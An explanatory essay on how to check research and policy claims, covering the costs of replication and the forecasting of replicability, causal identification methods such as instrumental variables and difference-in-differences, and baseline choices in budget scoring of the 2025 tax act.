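The best criterion depends on what the checker needs to know. Someone deciding whether a training scheme is worth its cost needs the size of the effect, because a drop from 0.25 to 0.10 could change the decision. Someone testing a theory may care only about its direction. Tyner and colleagues argue that the verdict on any one study matters little in the long run, because evidence accumulates. That is reasonable for a field of research, but a ministry may have to act on a single study.

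A team can at least choose its criterion before seeing the result. *R3PEATS* (2026), a plan from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), would require this of the replication centres it proposes. The plan would spend $161.71 million over five years, including $74.4 million on four such centres.

### What replications cost

The difficulties of repeating a study are best documented in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* by Errington, Denis and colleagues. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors, who gave no help with 32% of them. In one case the team waited more than a year for a legal agreement to obtain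 a piece of DNA, then gave up and remade the DNA.

The project had budgeted $25,000 per paper. Excluding administration and donated materials, it spent an average of $52,574 on each of the 29 papers that reached the laboratory, or about $30,500 per completed experiment. A replication took 197 weeks on average, nearly four years.

This was still much less than the cost of an original paper. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), from the think tank IFP, estimates that a typical NIH grant pays for about eight papers at $300,000 each, and that the full cost of a replication is about $75,000, a quarter as much. But the cancer project repeated only selected experiments from each paper, while the $300,000 covers all of a paper's experiments and presumably some failed ones too. Repeating everything in a paper would therefore cost more than $75,000.

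When participants are the main expense, a replication can easily cost more than the original. Suppose training costs £4,000 per person and half the participants receive it. Training would then cost about £250,000 in an original experiment with 123 people and about £1.6 million in a replication with 782.

Whether a replication is worth the money depends on how many people rely on the claim. IFP estimates that replicating a typical biomedical paper does about 16% as much good as spending the same money on new research. It estimates that replicating a paper likely to collect 600 citations, with a one-in-three chance of being unreliable, does almost eight times as much good as new research. Both estimates assume that a failed replication eventually reduces a paper's citations by about 35%, but the evidence for that is mixed.

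Funders can also limit costs by choosing studies that are quick to repeat. An NIH pilot offered up to $50,000 per study to pay a contract laboratory, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The work has to finish within a year, and NIH tells applicants that this probably rules out research on monkeys and apes. A similar limit would rule out most studies of how training affects earnings several years later.

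### Where new data is cheap

Sometimes another organisation has already collected suitable data. Of SCORE's 164 completed replications, 66 used existing data that the original authors hadn't analysed, such as another survey. These succeeded about as often as replications that collected new data (51.4% compared with 47.8%). The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that led this work, is now running the *Replicability Project* on health behaviour, which pays researchers $750 for each replication that uses existing data. That is about one-seventieth of what a replication cost in the cancer project, though it probably doesn't cover the researchers' time.

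Existing data can test a claim only if the people who collected it asked the relevant questions. A later wave of the same survey may also include many of the same people, which makes it a less independent test than it looks. If a few unusual respondents produced the original result, they may produce it again.

Online experiments are also cheap. At £2 per participant, 782 people cost less than £1,600. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 online replications of well-known psychology experiments, run by students at the University of Hong Kong as coursework. Sixteen succeeded. The students could reuse each experiment's basic design and copy questionnaires for free. Laboratory materials can become cheaper to reuse too. After remaking the missing DNA, the cancer project deposited it with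 a supplier that other laboratories can order it from.

### Predicting the result instead

If people could predict which studies will replicate, checkers could avoid much of the expense. In a *prediction market*, participants trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the contract's price serves as the estimated probability of replication.

In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of forecasting for SCORE. One used surveys and prediction markets, and the other had groups discuss each claim before giving estimates. Together they covered 3,000 papers, 37 of which had replications to compare with the forecasts. The markets classified 73% of these correctly and the discussion groups 68%. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, each method would rate the claim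 that replicated higher about 76% of the time. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* gives accuracies of 76% and 78%, but these come from each method's best-performing measure. With only 37 outcomes, any of these figures could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. The markets in Chandrashekar and colleagues' study predicted that 70% of the 28 experiments would replicate, and 57% did. Each trader received $50 to bet with, or about $200 per experiment. The researchers conclude that forecasts should complement replications rather than replace them. Forecasters may not need much experience, since *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and experienced participants.

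Automated systems have done worse. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) reports that none of SCORE's three systems could separate claims that replicated from those that didn't.

The Center for Open Science then held a public competition. It scored each team by the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the outcomes, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25, and lower is better. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and eight of 15 did in the third. In that third round, 61% of the claims rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. Such ratings are useful for deciding what to check first, but 39% of the top-rated claims still failed to replicate. After the second round, the Center said that models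 would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research.

The first two rounds used SCORE's claims, but the third used 41 claims about health behaviour, so some of what the systems had learned may not have carried over. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* raised this problem about an earlier model. The model's developers had trained it on 388 papers and applied it to more than 14,000, many from quite different fields.

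A statistical formula may predict replication as well as people or machines. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) tests a measure called predictive power and finds that its probabilities match actual replication rates almost exactly on average. But a forecast can match the average without helping anyone choose between studies. If half of all studies replicate, for example, giving every study a 50% chance matches the average perfectly.

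### Events that happened once

The claim that bank rescues prevented a depression in 2008 can't be checked on a new sample, because nobody can rerun the crisis without the rescues. A checker can test a more general claim behind it, such as "rescuing banks makes recessions shorter", on other crises. But even if that general claim is true, the claim about 2008 could be false, since rescues might usually help and still have made little difference that time.

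Even the general claim may take too long to test. If each country has a banking crisis every 25 years, 20 countries would take about 150 years to produce 123 new ones. Crises also tend to spread between countries, so 123 of them would provide less information than 123 independent cases. For questions like this, checkers mostly have to reanalyse existing data.

Less dramatic studies can also depend on when they were run. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that showed people material about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Material about Obama would now have a different meaning because he is no longer in office, while material about the current president would be about a different person. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, about presidents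 or about leaders in general, which may not be stated in the paper.

### What a failed replication shows

When a replication fails, the original claim may be false, the effect may depend on something that has changed, the replication may have been done badly, or the failure may be bad luck. How much a failure should lower someone's confidence in the claim depends heavily on the replication's power. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a replication with 123 people fails. By the formula used for the beetle traps, that chance falls to 17% if the claim implies a correlation of 0.25. If it implies a correlation of only 0.10, the chance falls only to 45%, so the failure is almost no evidence against the claim.

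This is why SCORE's success rate of about 50% doesn't mean that half the original claims were false. The blog Replication Index describes a more optimistic reading, in which most original studies got the direction right but overestimated the effect. SCORE's high power doesn't rule this out, because it is the power to detect effects as large as the published ones. A replication with 545 people has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.10.

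The optimistic reading does not easily explain the 10% of papers whose replications found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Even if every original effect were zero, chance would produce such a result in only about 2.5% of replications. Some of these effects may differ between places or periods, or some of the studies may have flaws that bias their results.

A change of context can legitimately explain a failed replication, but people can easily invent this explanation after seeing the result. Errington and colleagues describe a replication that used different cancer cell lines from the original. Reviewers approved the plan without raising concerns about this, but after the negative result they suggested that the cell lines might be the reason. They may have been right, but finding out would mean paying for another experiment with both sets of cells. For a policymaker, a failure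 caused by context is still useful if the new context resembles their own. A town deciding whether to copy a training scheme has more reason to care about a failed trial in a similar town than about whether the original trial was correct.

Sometimes a replication never tests the claim. One cancer experiment required at least 80% of the cells to carry a particular gene. The replication team couldn't reach that level, even with new cells and advice from the original authors, and eventually stopped. That casts some doubt on the original method but doesn't show whether the treatment worked.

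A successful replication can also mislead people, because the new study may repeat the old one's mistake. For example, if neither study of a training scheme adjusts for the greater motivation of people who join, recruiting six times as many of them will make the estimate more precise but leave it biased.

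## Causal claims that rest on untestable assumptions

Comparing people who joined a training programme with people who didn't is unfair if motivated people are more likely to join. To define a fair comparison, statisticians give each person two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), what happens if they take the programme, and Y(0), what happens if they don't. The causal effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). As Imbens and Xu recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), Jerzy Neyman devised this framework for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it to other studies.

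Nobody can both take a programme and not take it, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Researchers therefore usually estimate average effects, and they need some way to fill in the missing outcomes. A budget forecaster's baseline is a missing outcome too.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose half the jobseekers in a town take an employment programme, and a year later 70% of participants and 40% of non-participants have work. The programme may have raised everyone's chance of finding work by 30 percentage points. The same figures could also arise if it had no effect and the people who enrolled were already more likely to find work.

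| | Takers, with programme | Takers, without | Non-takers, with programme | Non-takers, without | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the data show | 70% | ? | ? | 40% | ? |
| World 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| World 2 | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 0 |

No analysis of these data can distinguish the two worlds, because the data are identical in both. A larger survey would only measure the 70% and the 40% more precisely.

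Around 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out what such data imply without any assumptions about the missing outcomes. If everyone took the programme, the takers' 70% employment rate would contribute 35 points to the overall rate and the non-takers would contribute between 0 and 50, so the overall rate would be between 35% and 85%. If nobody took it, the non-takers' 40% employment rate would contribute 20 points and the takers would contribute between 0 and 50, so the overall rate would be between 20% and 70%. The average effect therefore lies between 35 − 70 = −35 points and 85 − 20 = +65 points.

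For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so without assumptions such data can never show even whether a programme helps or harms.

Modest assumptions narrow the range considerably. If the programme never keeps anyone from having a job, the effect can't be below zero. If takers would do at least as well as non-takers under the same conditions, it can't be above 30 points. Economists call this *partial identification*, because the data and assumptions give a range, here 0 to 30 points, instead of a single number. World 1 is at the top of the range and World 2 at the bottom, so choosing between them takes a stronger assumption.

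### Four common designs

An *identification assumption* lets researchers interpret a statistical pattern as a causal effect. Some of these assumptions have *testable implications*, which are patterns that must appear in the data if the assumption is true. Checking for these patterns is one-sided because it can count against the assumption but can't prove it. Most non-experimental policy studies use one of four designs.

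| Design | Assumption | Evidence against it | What remains untestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for measured differences | Among people with the same records, joining is unrelated to how they would have done anyway | An apparent effect on something that happened before the scheme | Whether an unrecorded trait such as motivation matters |
| Instrumental variable | A nudge towards the scheme affects employment only through attendance | Changes in employment too large for attendance to explain | Whether the nudge has a smaller effect of its own |
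| Difference-in-differences | Two regions would have changed by the same amount without the scheme | A shock that hit only one of them | What the region with the scheme would have done without it |
| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below an eligibility cutoff are alike | Too many people on one side, or a jump in past earnings | Whether unrecorded traits also jump at the cutoff |

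### Adjusting for measured differences

The first design compares each taker with non-takers of the same age, schooling and past earnings. The data show whether such non-takers exist, a condition called *overlap*, but not why one of two people with identical records joined and the other didn't. The comparison is probably fair if the class was full, but not if one of them was more ambitious. Researchers call the assumption that no such unrecorded difference biases the comparison *unconfoundedness*, or "no unmeasured confounding". *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model* (2016) points out that this assumption, unlike those behind an instrumental variable, places no constraint on the data.

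In 1986 Robert LaLonde tested this design against a real experiment. The National Supported Work programme had provided up to a year of training and support to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former addicts, ex-offenders and mothers on welfare. Its evaluators had randomly assigned about half of the people they studied to a control group. In LaLonde's data, the experiment showed that the programme raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment would have to. The new estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the models that came close to the experimental result.

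Part of the problem was that the groups were so different. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba took a subset of the men who had an extra year of earnings records and compared them only with similar survey respondents. Their estimates came close to the experimental result for that subset, $1,794.

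Imbens and Xu repeated the comparison with modern methods. With one survey, every method found a positive effect, and after they removed people without close counterparts, the estimates centred on the experimental figure of $1,911 for the remaining men. With the other survey, the same procedure gave only negative estimates, while the experiment gave $306. (The samples were small enough for chance to explain that gap.)

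They also ran a *negative control*, or placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. Training began after 1975, so it can't have changed earnings in 1975. The experimental groups showed almost no difference, but every method that used survey respondents found a large negative "effect", even with the survey that had seemed to work. The main estimates could still be right, because they adjusted for 1975 earnings and the placebo test couldn't. But without the experiment, an evaluator would have had no good reason to trust the first survey more than the second.

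The methods agreed closely once the groups were similar, but they all assumed unconfoundedness, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption holds. Re-estimating a result under hundreds of specifications does not test the assumption either.

Some studies do pass placebo tests. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, and the tests supported unconfoundedness. This was partly because the survey recorded six years of earnings before the win, which capture much of what makes people different.

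### Instrumental variables

An *instrumental variable* makes people more likely to join a programme without otherwise affecting the result. Suppose an agency sends invitations to half its jobseekers, chosen at random. Attendance is 20% without a letter and 60% with one, while employment is 45% without a letter and 53% with one. Assume that the letter affects employment only by bringing people to the course, and that it deters nobody from attending (*monotonicity*). The extra 8 points of employment then come from the extra 40 points of attendance, so the course raised the chance of work by 8/40, or 20 percentage points, for people who attended because of the letter.

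The assumption that the letter works only through attendance is called the *exclusion restriction*. If it is false because the letter included a list of vacancies, the list could account for all 8 points and the course could be useless.

Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper that dates from 1995, found a way to catch some failures of this kind. Let Z be 1 for people who get a letter, X be 1 for people who attend and Y be 1 for people who find work, with 0 for everyone else. If the instrument is valid, then for both x = 0 and x = 1:

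$$P(Y=0, X=x \mid Z=0) + P(Y=1, X=x \mid Z=1) \le 1$$

$$P(Y=1, X=x \mid Z=0) + P(Y=0, X=x \mid Z=1) \le 1$$

To see why, suppose that 70% of the people without a letter stay away and find no work, while 60% of those with a letter stay away and find work. The agency chose the recipients at random, so apart from chance both groups contain the same mix of people. Because the two shares add up to 130%, at least 30% of people would stay away with or without a letter but find work only if they got one. The letter must therefore affect employment by some route other than attendance.

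The vacancy list passes this test. If attendance is unrelated to employment within each group, the largest of the four sums is only 65%. The data also pass a stricter version that Pearl gives for instruments that discourage nobody from attending. For a yes-or-no programme, any data that satisfy the four inequalities could have come from a valid instrument, so no other test on the same three variables could show that the list is an invalid instrument. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Miranda, 2026) extends such tests to programmes with several options and shows how to distinguish failures of exclusion from failures of monotonicity.

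Pearl suspected that even this check becomes impossible if the treatment, such as hours of training, can take any value. *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) confirmed this for models that don't restrict how the treatment and outcome arise. Fairly weak restrictions make the instrument testable again.

### Seventy instruments in political science

In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) reran 70 instrumental-variable analyses from 67 articles in three leading journals. In 51 of the analyses, the treatment was continuous, so Pearl's inequalities didn't apply. About 60% of the instruments relied on theory or background knowledge, such as the assumption that rainfall on election day affects the result only through a particular channel. Only 12 came from randomised experiments.

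The instrumental-variable estimate was larger than the ordinary regression estimate in 68 of the 70 analyses, and at least five times larger in 24. This is odd, because researchers usually use an instrument when they fear that the ordinary estimate is too large. They said they thought the ordinary estimate was too small in only 21% of the studies.

A weak instrument can turn a minor flaw into a large error. If the vacancy list in the invitation letter raises employment by one point and the letter raises attendance by 40 points, the estimated effect of the course is off by 1/40, or 2.5 points. If the letter raises attendance by only four points, the estimate is off by 25 points. Lal and colleagues found the pattern such flaws would produce. Among the non-experimental instruments, the gap between the two estimates was larger when the instrument was weaker. They found almost no such relationship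 among the randomised instruments, although with 12 studies they could easily have missed one.

Selective publication could explain part of the pattern too, since it exaggerates imprecise estimates the most. Programmes may also work unusually well for the people an instrument influences, but Lal and colleagues calculate that differences between people would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap. They conclude that many of the estimates are probably biased, but they can't tell which.

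A negative control can sometimes help. If the agency had also sent letters to a town with no course, employment there shouldn't have risen, and any rise would have revealed the effect of the vacancy list. Many studies have no such group.

### Instruments proposed by AI

*IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models look for instruments. One set of agents proposes candidates and possible confounders. Two critics then judge whether each candidate affects the outcome only through the treatment, and whether it is independent of the confounders. If a candidate satisfies both critics, the system tests statistically whether it predicts the treatment. The system can do this for any pair of variables in a database of more than 500 social and economic indicators.

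The researchers first tested five models on five questions for which scholars had already discredited an instrument, and the models proposed that instrument in 21 of the 25 cases. One was rainfall, used to estimate the effect of economic activity on civil conflict, which fails if rain affects conflict in other ways. Sheth and colleagues report that the critics often rejected such proposals. The five models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and current models probably recall the criticisms better.

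However, a critic that knows the criticisms of an instrument may still misjudge its validity. An economist who reviewed the output found the critics' reasoning generally sound, but noticed that the accepted and rejected instruments often differed more in generality than in validity. The accepted ones tended to be broader and less debated, while the rejected ones were more specific and often had known critiques. A critic that relies on the literature may therefore approve a new instrument only because nobody has criticized it yet.

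For new questions, the researchers checked whether two proposed instruments gave similar estimates. The estimates differed by about half as much as estimates from randomly chosen variables did. This is weak evidence of validity, because two instruments can share a flaw. If the agency mentioned the same vacancies in its phone calls as in its letters, both instruments would make a useless course look equally good.

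AI can therefore make instruments much easier to propose without making the exclusion restriction any easier to test. It may help with part of the argument by searching past research for other routes from the instrument to the outcome. A convincing route is a good reason to reject an instrument, but finding none mostly shows that nobody has reported one.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose employment rises from 60% to 66% in a region that introduces a training scheme, and from 55% to 58% in a neighbouring region that doesn't. A *difference-in-differences* study subtracts the neighbour's 3-point rise from the 6-point rise and attributes the remaining 3 points to the scheme. The regions can start from different levels, but this estimate relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that employment in the first region would also have risen by 3 points without the scheme.

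Researchers usually check whether the regions moved together in earlier years. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains why matching trends don't prove the assumption. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, but this doesn't show that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, make them taller. Noisy data can also hide a difference in earlier trends. If two regions are steadily drifting apart and the check has only a 50% chance of detecting it, a scheme that does nothing can have a 50% chance of appearing to have a significant effect.

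Earlier trends don't strictly have to match either. If a factory closed in one region five years before the scheme, employment in the two regions may have diverged then and moved together since. Some methods use only the last period before the scheme as their baseline, so they need parallel trends only from then on.

The assumption also depends on the units. Suppose average earnings rise from £20,000 to £22,000 in the comparison region and from £30,000 to £32,500 in the region with the scheme. If both regions would have gained the same number of pounds without the scheme, it raised earnings by £500. If both would have grown by the same percentage, earnings in the region with the scheme would have reached £33,000 without it, so the scheme lowered them by £500.

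Instead of deciding whether trends are parallel, a checker can ask how far from parallel they would have to be to change the conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed a method for this. In the simple form given by Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, the effect lies within

$$\text{estimate} \pm M \times \text{largest earlier difference in trends}.$$

M is the largest violation of parallel trends that the checker allows after the scheme begins, as a multiple of the largest violation before it. If the two regions' yearly changes never differed by more than one point before the scheme, the 3-point estimate becomes 2 to 4 points for M = 1 and 1 to 5 for M = 2. At M = 3 the range reaches zero, so 3 is the *breakdown value*. The full method also allows for sampling error, which widens the ranges.

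A reader still has to judge whether 3 is a lot. It would be surprising for the regions to drift apart three times as fast as they ever had before in a calm period, but it might not be if the scheme began just as a severe recession did.

Leavitt shows that these ranges can be far too reassuring. Suppose employment had been rising by about one point a year in both regions, and the yearly changes had differed by at most 0.2 points. When the scheme starts, employment rises by one point again in the region with the scheme but falls by two points in the other. The estimate is 3 points and the breakdown value is 15, which looks extremely robust. Yet employment in the region with the scheme grew at its usual rate, and if it would have done so anyway, the scheme had no effect. Leavitt's alternative bases the range on how much predictions of what would have happened without the scheme disagree. Here,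 predicting from the region's own trend and predicting from the other region give answers about 3 points apart, so even M = 1 gives a range of roughly 0 to 6.

### Regression discontinuity

If an agency offers training only to people who score at least 50 on a needs assessment, researchers can compare those who scored 50 with those who scored 49. This *regression discontinuity* design assumes that neither applicants nor staff manipulate scores to move people across the cutoff. If 600 people scored 50 and only 400 scored 49, caseworkers have probably been adjusting scores. A jump in past earnings at the cutoff would also be suspicious.

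But if caseworkers moved 50 keen applicants up a point and 50 reluctant ones down a point, the number of applicants on each side of the cutoff would stay the same. Only a record of motivation would reveal the changes. Another benefit with the same cutoff would cause a different problem, but a checker can find out whether one exists by reading the rules.

The threshold makes this design easier to defend than most, because someone can find out how the agency set the scores. But the estimate covers only people near the cutoff, who may be few, and it gives little information about applicants who scored 80.

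### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* can also quantify doubt about unmeasured confounding. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a version for matched pairs. Suppose researchers pair each person who took a course with a similar person who didn't. In 100 of the pairs, exactly one person found work, and in 65 of those it was the person who took the course. If the course did nothing and joining was random within each pair, this would happen in about half of the 100 pairs, and the probability of 65 or more would be about 0.2%.

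Suppose a hidden trait could make one person's odds of joining up to Γ times the other's. If the course did nothing, the chance that the taker is the one with work could be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ). With Γ = 1.25, that chance is 56%, and the probability of 65 or more rises to about 4%. With Γ = 1.5, the chance is 60%, and the probability is about 18%. The result stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.3, so a trait that raised the odds of joining by 30% could explain it if the trait also very strongly predicted finding work. By contrast, Rosenbaum reanalysed a 1960s study of heavy smoking and lung cancer and found that the link stayed significant until Γ was above 5.

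Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett devised a measure for ordinary regressions that a reader can calculate from a published table. Their *robustness value* is the share of the remaining variation, in both joining and the outcome, that a hidden factor would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and d is the degrees of freedom (roughly the sample size), then

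$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \quad f = |t|/\sqrt{d}.$$

An estimate with t = 4 and d = 400 has a robustness value of 18%. With the same t and d = 10,000, the value is 4%. The two estimates are equally significant, but a much weaker hidden factor could fully explain the second. If past earnings account for 6% of the remaining variation in both joining and the outcome, a hidden factor as strong as past earnings could fully explain the second estimate but not the first.

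These calculations take minutes, but they don't show whether the hidden factor exists. Judging that requires knowledge of the scheme, and a caseworker may have more of it than a statistician. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) describes an adaptation of Rosenbaum's approach for difference-in-differences, which gives checkers an alternative to using multiples of past trends.

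Removing one source of bias can also make another worse. Political scientists often compare each country with its own past, so that permanent differences between countries can't distort the result. *Reliable Panel Regression* (Rosenberg 2026) shows that this can discard most of the real variation in things that change slowly, such as how democratic a country is, and keep most of the measurement error. If 90% of the total variation in a measure is real and 75% of the total is between countries, comparisons over time recover only 60% of the true effect. Suppose these comparisons give an estimate of 3, and comparisons that include differences between countries give 10. Correcting the estimate of 3 for measurement error gives 3/0.6 = 5. If the estimate of 10 is too high on balance, the true effect is between 5 and 10, and the data can't narrow that range.

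### What a lottery changes

If the town in the first example had offered places by lottery, and everyone had accepted the result, the two worlds would have produced different data. In World 1, 70% of the winners and 40% of the losers would have found work. In World 2, about 55% of each group would have found work, because both groups would have contained the same mix of well-placed and badly placed people. The groups could still have differed by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

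When the agency assigns places by lottery, the checker no longer has to ask whether the researchers recorded every relevant trait. Most of the identification assumption is now a claim about what the agency did. Before the draw, the agency can publish a list of applicants identified by code and the software that will pick the winners, and name a future public lottery whose numbers the software will use. Anyone can then rerun the software and get the same winners, so the published files serve as a certificate. An auditor can compare the winners with the attendance records to see whether staff gave places to anyone else. These checks might take a day and require no judgment about what motivates jobseekers.

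Comparing the two groups' ages and past earnings is a weaker check, because even a fair lottery would produce about one significant difference across 20 characteristics.

If some winners don't attend, the lottery still gives a fair estimate of the effect of offering a place. To estimate the effect of attending, researchers have to use the lottery as an instrument, which again requires the exclusion restriction. As Pearl explains, randomising rules out a common cause of the offer and the outcome, but not a direct effect of the offer on the outcome. For example, losing the lottery might discourage people from looking for work.

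A different problem, *attrition*, arises when people drop out before their outcomes are measured. The National Supported Work data that LaLonde used leave out many participants who never completed the follow-up interviews. Suppose an evaluator can't trace 10% of each group, and that 60% of the remaining winners and 55% of the remaining losers have work. By Manski's reasoning, the employment rate is between 54% and 64% for all the winners and between 49.5% and 59.5% for all the losers, so the effect could be anywhere from −5.5 to +14.5 percentage points. Tax records would help, because they cover people who miss the interviews.

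*Spillovers* can make a perfectly conducted trial misleading. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a course, half win places, and 550 of the 1,000 would have found work if the course hadn't existed. The course helps the winners get jobs that the losers would otherwise have taken, so 300 winners and 250 losers find work. The trial shows a 10-point effect, but total employment hasn't changed. To detect this, researchers must randomise whole towns or vary the share of people who get places across towns. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this with a job-placement scheme across 235 areas of France, and found that part of the participants' gain came at the expense of other jobseekers. Such trials cost far more because they need many towns.

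A lottery also doesn't reveal who benefited. If 70% of winners and 40% of losers find work, the programme may have helped 30% of people and harmed nobody, or helped 60% and harmed 30%. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) proves a related result for outcomes such as earnings. Any method that gives reliable ranges for the effect on one person whenever unconfoundedness and overlap hold must give ranges of infinite average length. Methods that give narrower ranges rely on further assumptions.

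A trial measures the effect on the people who took part, where it took place. In the National Supported Work trial, women gained a lot and young people almost nothing, so the average effect depended heavily on who enrolled. A town can adjust for this if it knows the effect on each group. Suppose a course raises employment by 20 percentage points among the long-term unemployed and does nothing for anyone else. If the long-term unemployed made up 80% of the trial, the average effect there was 16 points. In a town where they make up 20% of jobseekers, it would be 4 points. But this calculation assumes that the long-term unemployed would respond the same way in both places, and the trial can't test that because it took place in only one of them.

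## Budget scores that depend on the baseline and the model

A trial can measure the effect of a training scheme by comparing people who took part with people who didn't. A national tax law applies to everybody, and legislators want to know its effect before it starts, so forecasters have to calculate the effect with a model. Checks on such calculations are usually model-relative, like adding up the savings from the programme closures.

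The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, lets American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits as soon as they buy it. In the White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, a chapter from 2026, the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimates how much more equipment they will buy. It starts from the *user cost of capital*, the return that equipment has to earn before tax to be worth buying:

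$$\text{user cost} = (r+\delta)\,\frac{1-tz}{1-t}$$

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, t is the tax rate on profits, and z is the share of the price that the company can deduct, with later deductions counted at less than face value. The Council sets t at 25.3%. Raising z from 0.85 to 1 lowers the fraction from 1.051 to 1, so the user cost falls by 4.8%. The Council assumes that investment rises by 1% for every 1% fall in the user cost, which gives a 4.8% rise in investment.

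Anyone with a calculator can confirm this arithmetic in a minute, but the arithmetic doesn't show that companies respond so strongly. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates what bills will cost, assumes a weaker response. In the model that CBO (2026) describes, a 6.6% rise in the user cost reduces investment by 4.6%. At that rate, the equipment provision would raise investment by about 3.4%. The Council's calculation also holds r fixed, although a law that adds to government debt may raise interest rates.

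### From a bill to a score

A *budget score* is an estimate of how much a bill will add to or subtract from government deficits, usually over ten years. Estimators produce one roughly as follows:

1. They read the bill to establish whose taxes and benefits it changes, and when. The new deduction for tips, for example, ends after 2028.
2. They project revenue and spending without the bill. This is the baseline.
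3. They project both again with the bill, allowing for responses such as claiming a new tax credit or moving income to avoid tax, but holding the size of the economy fixed. The difference from the baseline is the *conventional score*.
4. For some major bills, they also let the bill change economic growth and interest rates, which gives a *dynamic score*.

The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a congressional committee with its own economists, supplies the official estimates of tax revenue, and CBO combines them with its own spending estimates.

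### One law, two baselines

Most of the 2025 Act extends tax cuts from 2017 that would otherwise have expired. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reports two CBO scores for the final law. The Act adds $3.4 trillion to deficits between 2025 and 2034 when measured against *current law*, under which the tax cuts expire, but saves $366 billion when measured against *current policy*, under which they continue.

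Suppose a family pays $10,000 in tax this year because of a temporary tax cut, and will owe $12,000 next year when the cut expires. A bill would set next year's tax at $9,600 and reduce the family's benefits by $600. Compared with current law, under which the tax cut expires, the government loses $2,400 in tax and saves $600 in benefits, so the bill costs $1,800. Compared with current policy, under which the tax cut continues, the government loses $400 in tax and saves the same $600, so the bill saves $200.

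The same is true of the real figures. The Act cuts spending by $1,091 billion under either baseline, but it reduces revenue by $4,486 billion under one and $726 billion under the other. The $3,760 billion difference in revenue equals the difference between the two scores, so the choice of baseline explains the entire gap.

Statutes from 1974 and 1985 require CBO to base its baseline on current law. It also makes sense to count extensions as a cost, because the original score of an eight-year tax cut covers only those eight years. If extending the cut then counted as free, no score would ever include the cost of the later years.

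The Council objects that the current-law baseline contains a $4 trillion tax rise that nobody had experienced. Revenue in that baseline climbs from 17.1% of GDP to 18.2% by 2034, so any bill that prevents part of the rise appears to lose money. But the baseline departs from current law on spending. CBO explains in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) that it must assume food stamps will continue after their authorisation expires and Social Security will pay full benefits after its main trust fund runs out. Such assumptions added $3.1 trillion to the deficits it projected for 2026–2035. Extending an expiring spending programme can therefore look free when extending an expiring tax cut doesn't.

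It is fair to criticise this inconsistency, though it could equally be a reason to let the spending programmes expire in the baseline too. A score against current law shows how much more the government will borrow because Congress acted, while a score against current policy shows how much a bill changes what people pay and receive now.

The choice of baseline also mattered under Senate rules, which make it hard to pass a budget bill with a simple majority if it adds to deficits after the period it covers. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) analyzes the largest part of a Senate draft, which contained the tax cuts. That part would add to deficits after 2034 when measured against current law, but not when measured against the baseline chosen by the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, which according to CBO (2025) extended 26 provisions of the 2017 law.

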